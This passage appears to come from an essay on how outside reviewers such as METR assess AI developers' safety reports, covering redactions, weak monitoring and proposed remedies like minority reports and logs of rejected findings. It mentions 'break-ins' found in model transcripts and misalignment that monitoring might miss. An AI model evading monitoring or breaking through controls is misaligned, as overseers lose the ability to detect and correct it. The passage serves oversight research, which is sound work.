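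METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples that the public version did not.

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was probably low as of July 2026, but disagreed about how well the company had shown this. Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. The withheld examples also made them think Anthropic's monitoring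 of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A low risk may stay low as models improve if it results from good safeguards, but it may not if the models are merely too weak to cause a catastrophe.

The agreement between Anthropic and METR is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could easily have missed whatever Anthropic's staff had missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed or edited the review, though it made no redactions. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

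Simple miscounting can change a finding. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research. For the report, Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of a model, and it had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied partly on its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

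METR later received much greater access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought the company's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold by the time of the August report.

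The public and private versions of that report also differed in how certain they sounded. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but did not show readers how uncertain that estimate was.

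Outside reviewers can face the same limits when they publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

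Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgements, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. Anthropic responds to this kind of concern by saying that some evidence could help malicious people or competitors, and that independent reviewers can examine it instead. This is reasonable for instructions that would help an attacker but less convincing for evidence that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily check which kind a company has withheld.

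### Keeping findings on the record

A minority report lets people who disagree with a decision explain why in a document attached to it. The three *jibangdae* graduates could write a paragraph about the careers advice, and a developer would then read their reason instead of the label "safe". Anthropic did something similar in October 2025, when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) together with an internal review and an independent one by METR. This example shows that a company can publish criticism of its own report, but not whether doing so leads to more repairs, since there was no similar report without reviews for comparison.

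A log of rejected findings would record each flaw in the finder's words, who removed it, why, and what evidence would reopen the question. In the earlier example of a system with 40 flaws, the panel described 18 correctly and reported nine, so the log would contain the other nine. METR's table of redacted evidence partly serves this purpose, because readers can see what kinds of evidence are missing. But a company may worry that a log could help attackers or appear in a lawsuit, and a manager can avoid both risks by not keeping one. The case for logs is based on what later readers would need, not on experimental results.

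Separating finders from product owners prevents anyone who wants to launch a product from deciding what its testers report. *Organization Matters* gives some support for this, since testers close to the developers became predictable. But working for another company didn't protect the tester whose boss favoured the defenders or the one ordered to stop attacking the weather software, because someone with an interest in the result could still direct the exercise. The separation also has to cover money and the power to end a test. Anthropic writes that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which removes one conflict of interest but leaves the company in control of access.

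*Organization Matters* also proposes starting red teaming early in development and doing research with users, but it does not test either proposal.

Outside disclosure channels let people who find flaws report them elsewhere, such as to a regulator, a public database of flaws or an independent evaluator. In *Organization Matters*, two academic red teamers said that people in their position often report directly to regulators, while companies largely avoid doing so. Confidentiality agreements would need an exception for such reports.

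Preparing evidence for an outsider can reveal a flaw. Before its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 and found three break-ins. That scan missed some transcripts, which staff noticed only in August, while collecting material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. This is one case, and staff might have found the transcripts anyway.

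Voting rules are the easiest of these remedies to test, because DICES includes every individual rating. Researchers could apply different thresholds to the same 350 conversations and count how many of the experts' objections each threshold keeps. To test minority reports and logs, they could give two groups of managers the same list of flaws, show only one group the dissents and rejected findings, and compare which flaws each group decides to fix.
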